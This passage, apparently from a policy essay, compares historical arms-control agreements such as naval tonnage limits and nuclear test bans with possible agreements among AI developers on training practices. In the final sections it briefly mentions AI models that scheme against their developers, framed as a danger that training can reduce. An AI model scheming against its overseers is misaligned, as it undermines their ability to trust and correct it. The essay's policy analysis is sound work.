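| 35,000-ton limit | Any outsider | Ships yes, their size no | A few years with smaller ships | Each party, after talks | Raised to 45,000 tons |
| 1958 moratorium | Three powers, and arguably France | Large tests yes, preparations no | Months of lost testing | Each party | Lasted 34 months |
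| 1985 Soviet halt | The United States | Yes | More than 20 tests behind | The Soviet Union | The United States never joined |
| 1992 US law | Any other country | Yes, except for very small tests | Low for the United States | Nobody, as it needed only a foreign test | Condition met, but no American test |
| 1996 test-ban treaty | 44 states | Yes, except for very small tests | Low for states with many past tests | Nobody, as it needed only ratifications | Not in force, but widely observed |
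| EU climate offer | Other large economies | Yes, after a year or two | Higher energy costs than competitors | EU governments | Never triggered |

Conditions that anyone could check by counting caused the fewest arguments. Nobody disputed that Japan had refused the gun limit or that India had tested nuclear weapons. When a party judged for itself whether a condition had been met, its verdict tended to match what it already wanted. The Americans accepted weak evidence in 1938 because they wanted larger ships, and the EU could always judge other countries' efforts inadequate. But a clear condition did not guarantee success, since a single state could block the gun limit, and the test ban is still blocked by nine.

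The number of parties seems to matter less than whether each one wants restraint for its own reasons. The 1985 halt needed only one more country to join and failed, while most of the world observes a test ban that is not in force. Being able to see what the other parties were doing didn't keep an agreement going once one of them wanted to leave, although it did let the others respond. The eight cases had very different stakes, so we can't tell from them which feature matters most.

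### How training an AI model is different

A seismometer can detect a large nuclear explosion on the other side of the world, and an attaché could at least see that a shipyard was busy. Outsiders cannot see what a developer rewards during training, so AI developers would need inspectors, even though the naval powers managed without them.

The parties in these cases were also states. Frontier developers have to worry that a new rival will appear within a year, which the five naval powers of 1922 did not. Companies that agree with their rivals to build less may face a lawsuit, but no court could punish a government for doing so. On the other hand, a national government can compel every developer in its territory to join, while no authority above the naval powers could force Japan to.

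Limiting a battleship to 35,000 tons made it no safer for its own crew, so a navy gained from the limit only if its rivals also kept to it. By contrast, a developer that trains its models not to scheme reduces a danger to itself even if no rival does the same. That should make the practice easier to sustain than a naval limit. It also makes retaliation less useful than it was in 1961, when the United States could hope to catch up by resuming nuclear tests.

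The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests is probably the closest parallel. The tests spread fallout over the countries that ran them as well as everyone else, so each government had its own reason to stop. Each could also move its tests underground and keep developing weapons. A developer would likewise find it easier to give up rewards for shorter reasoning if it had another way to save computing power.
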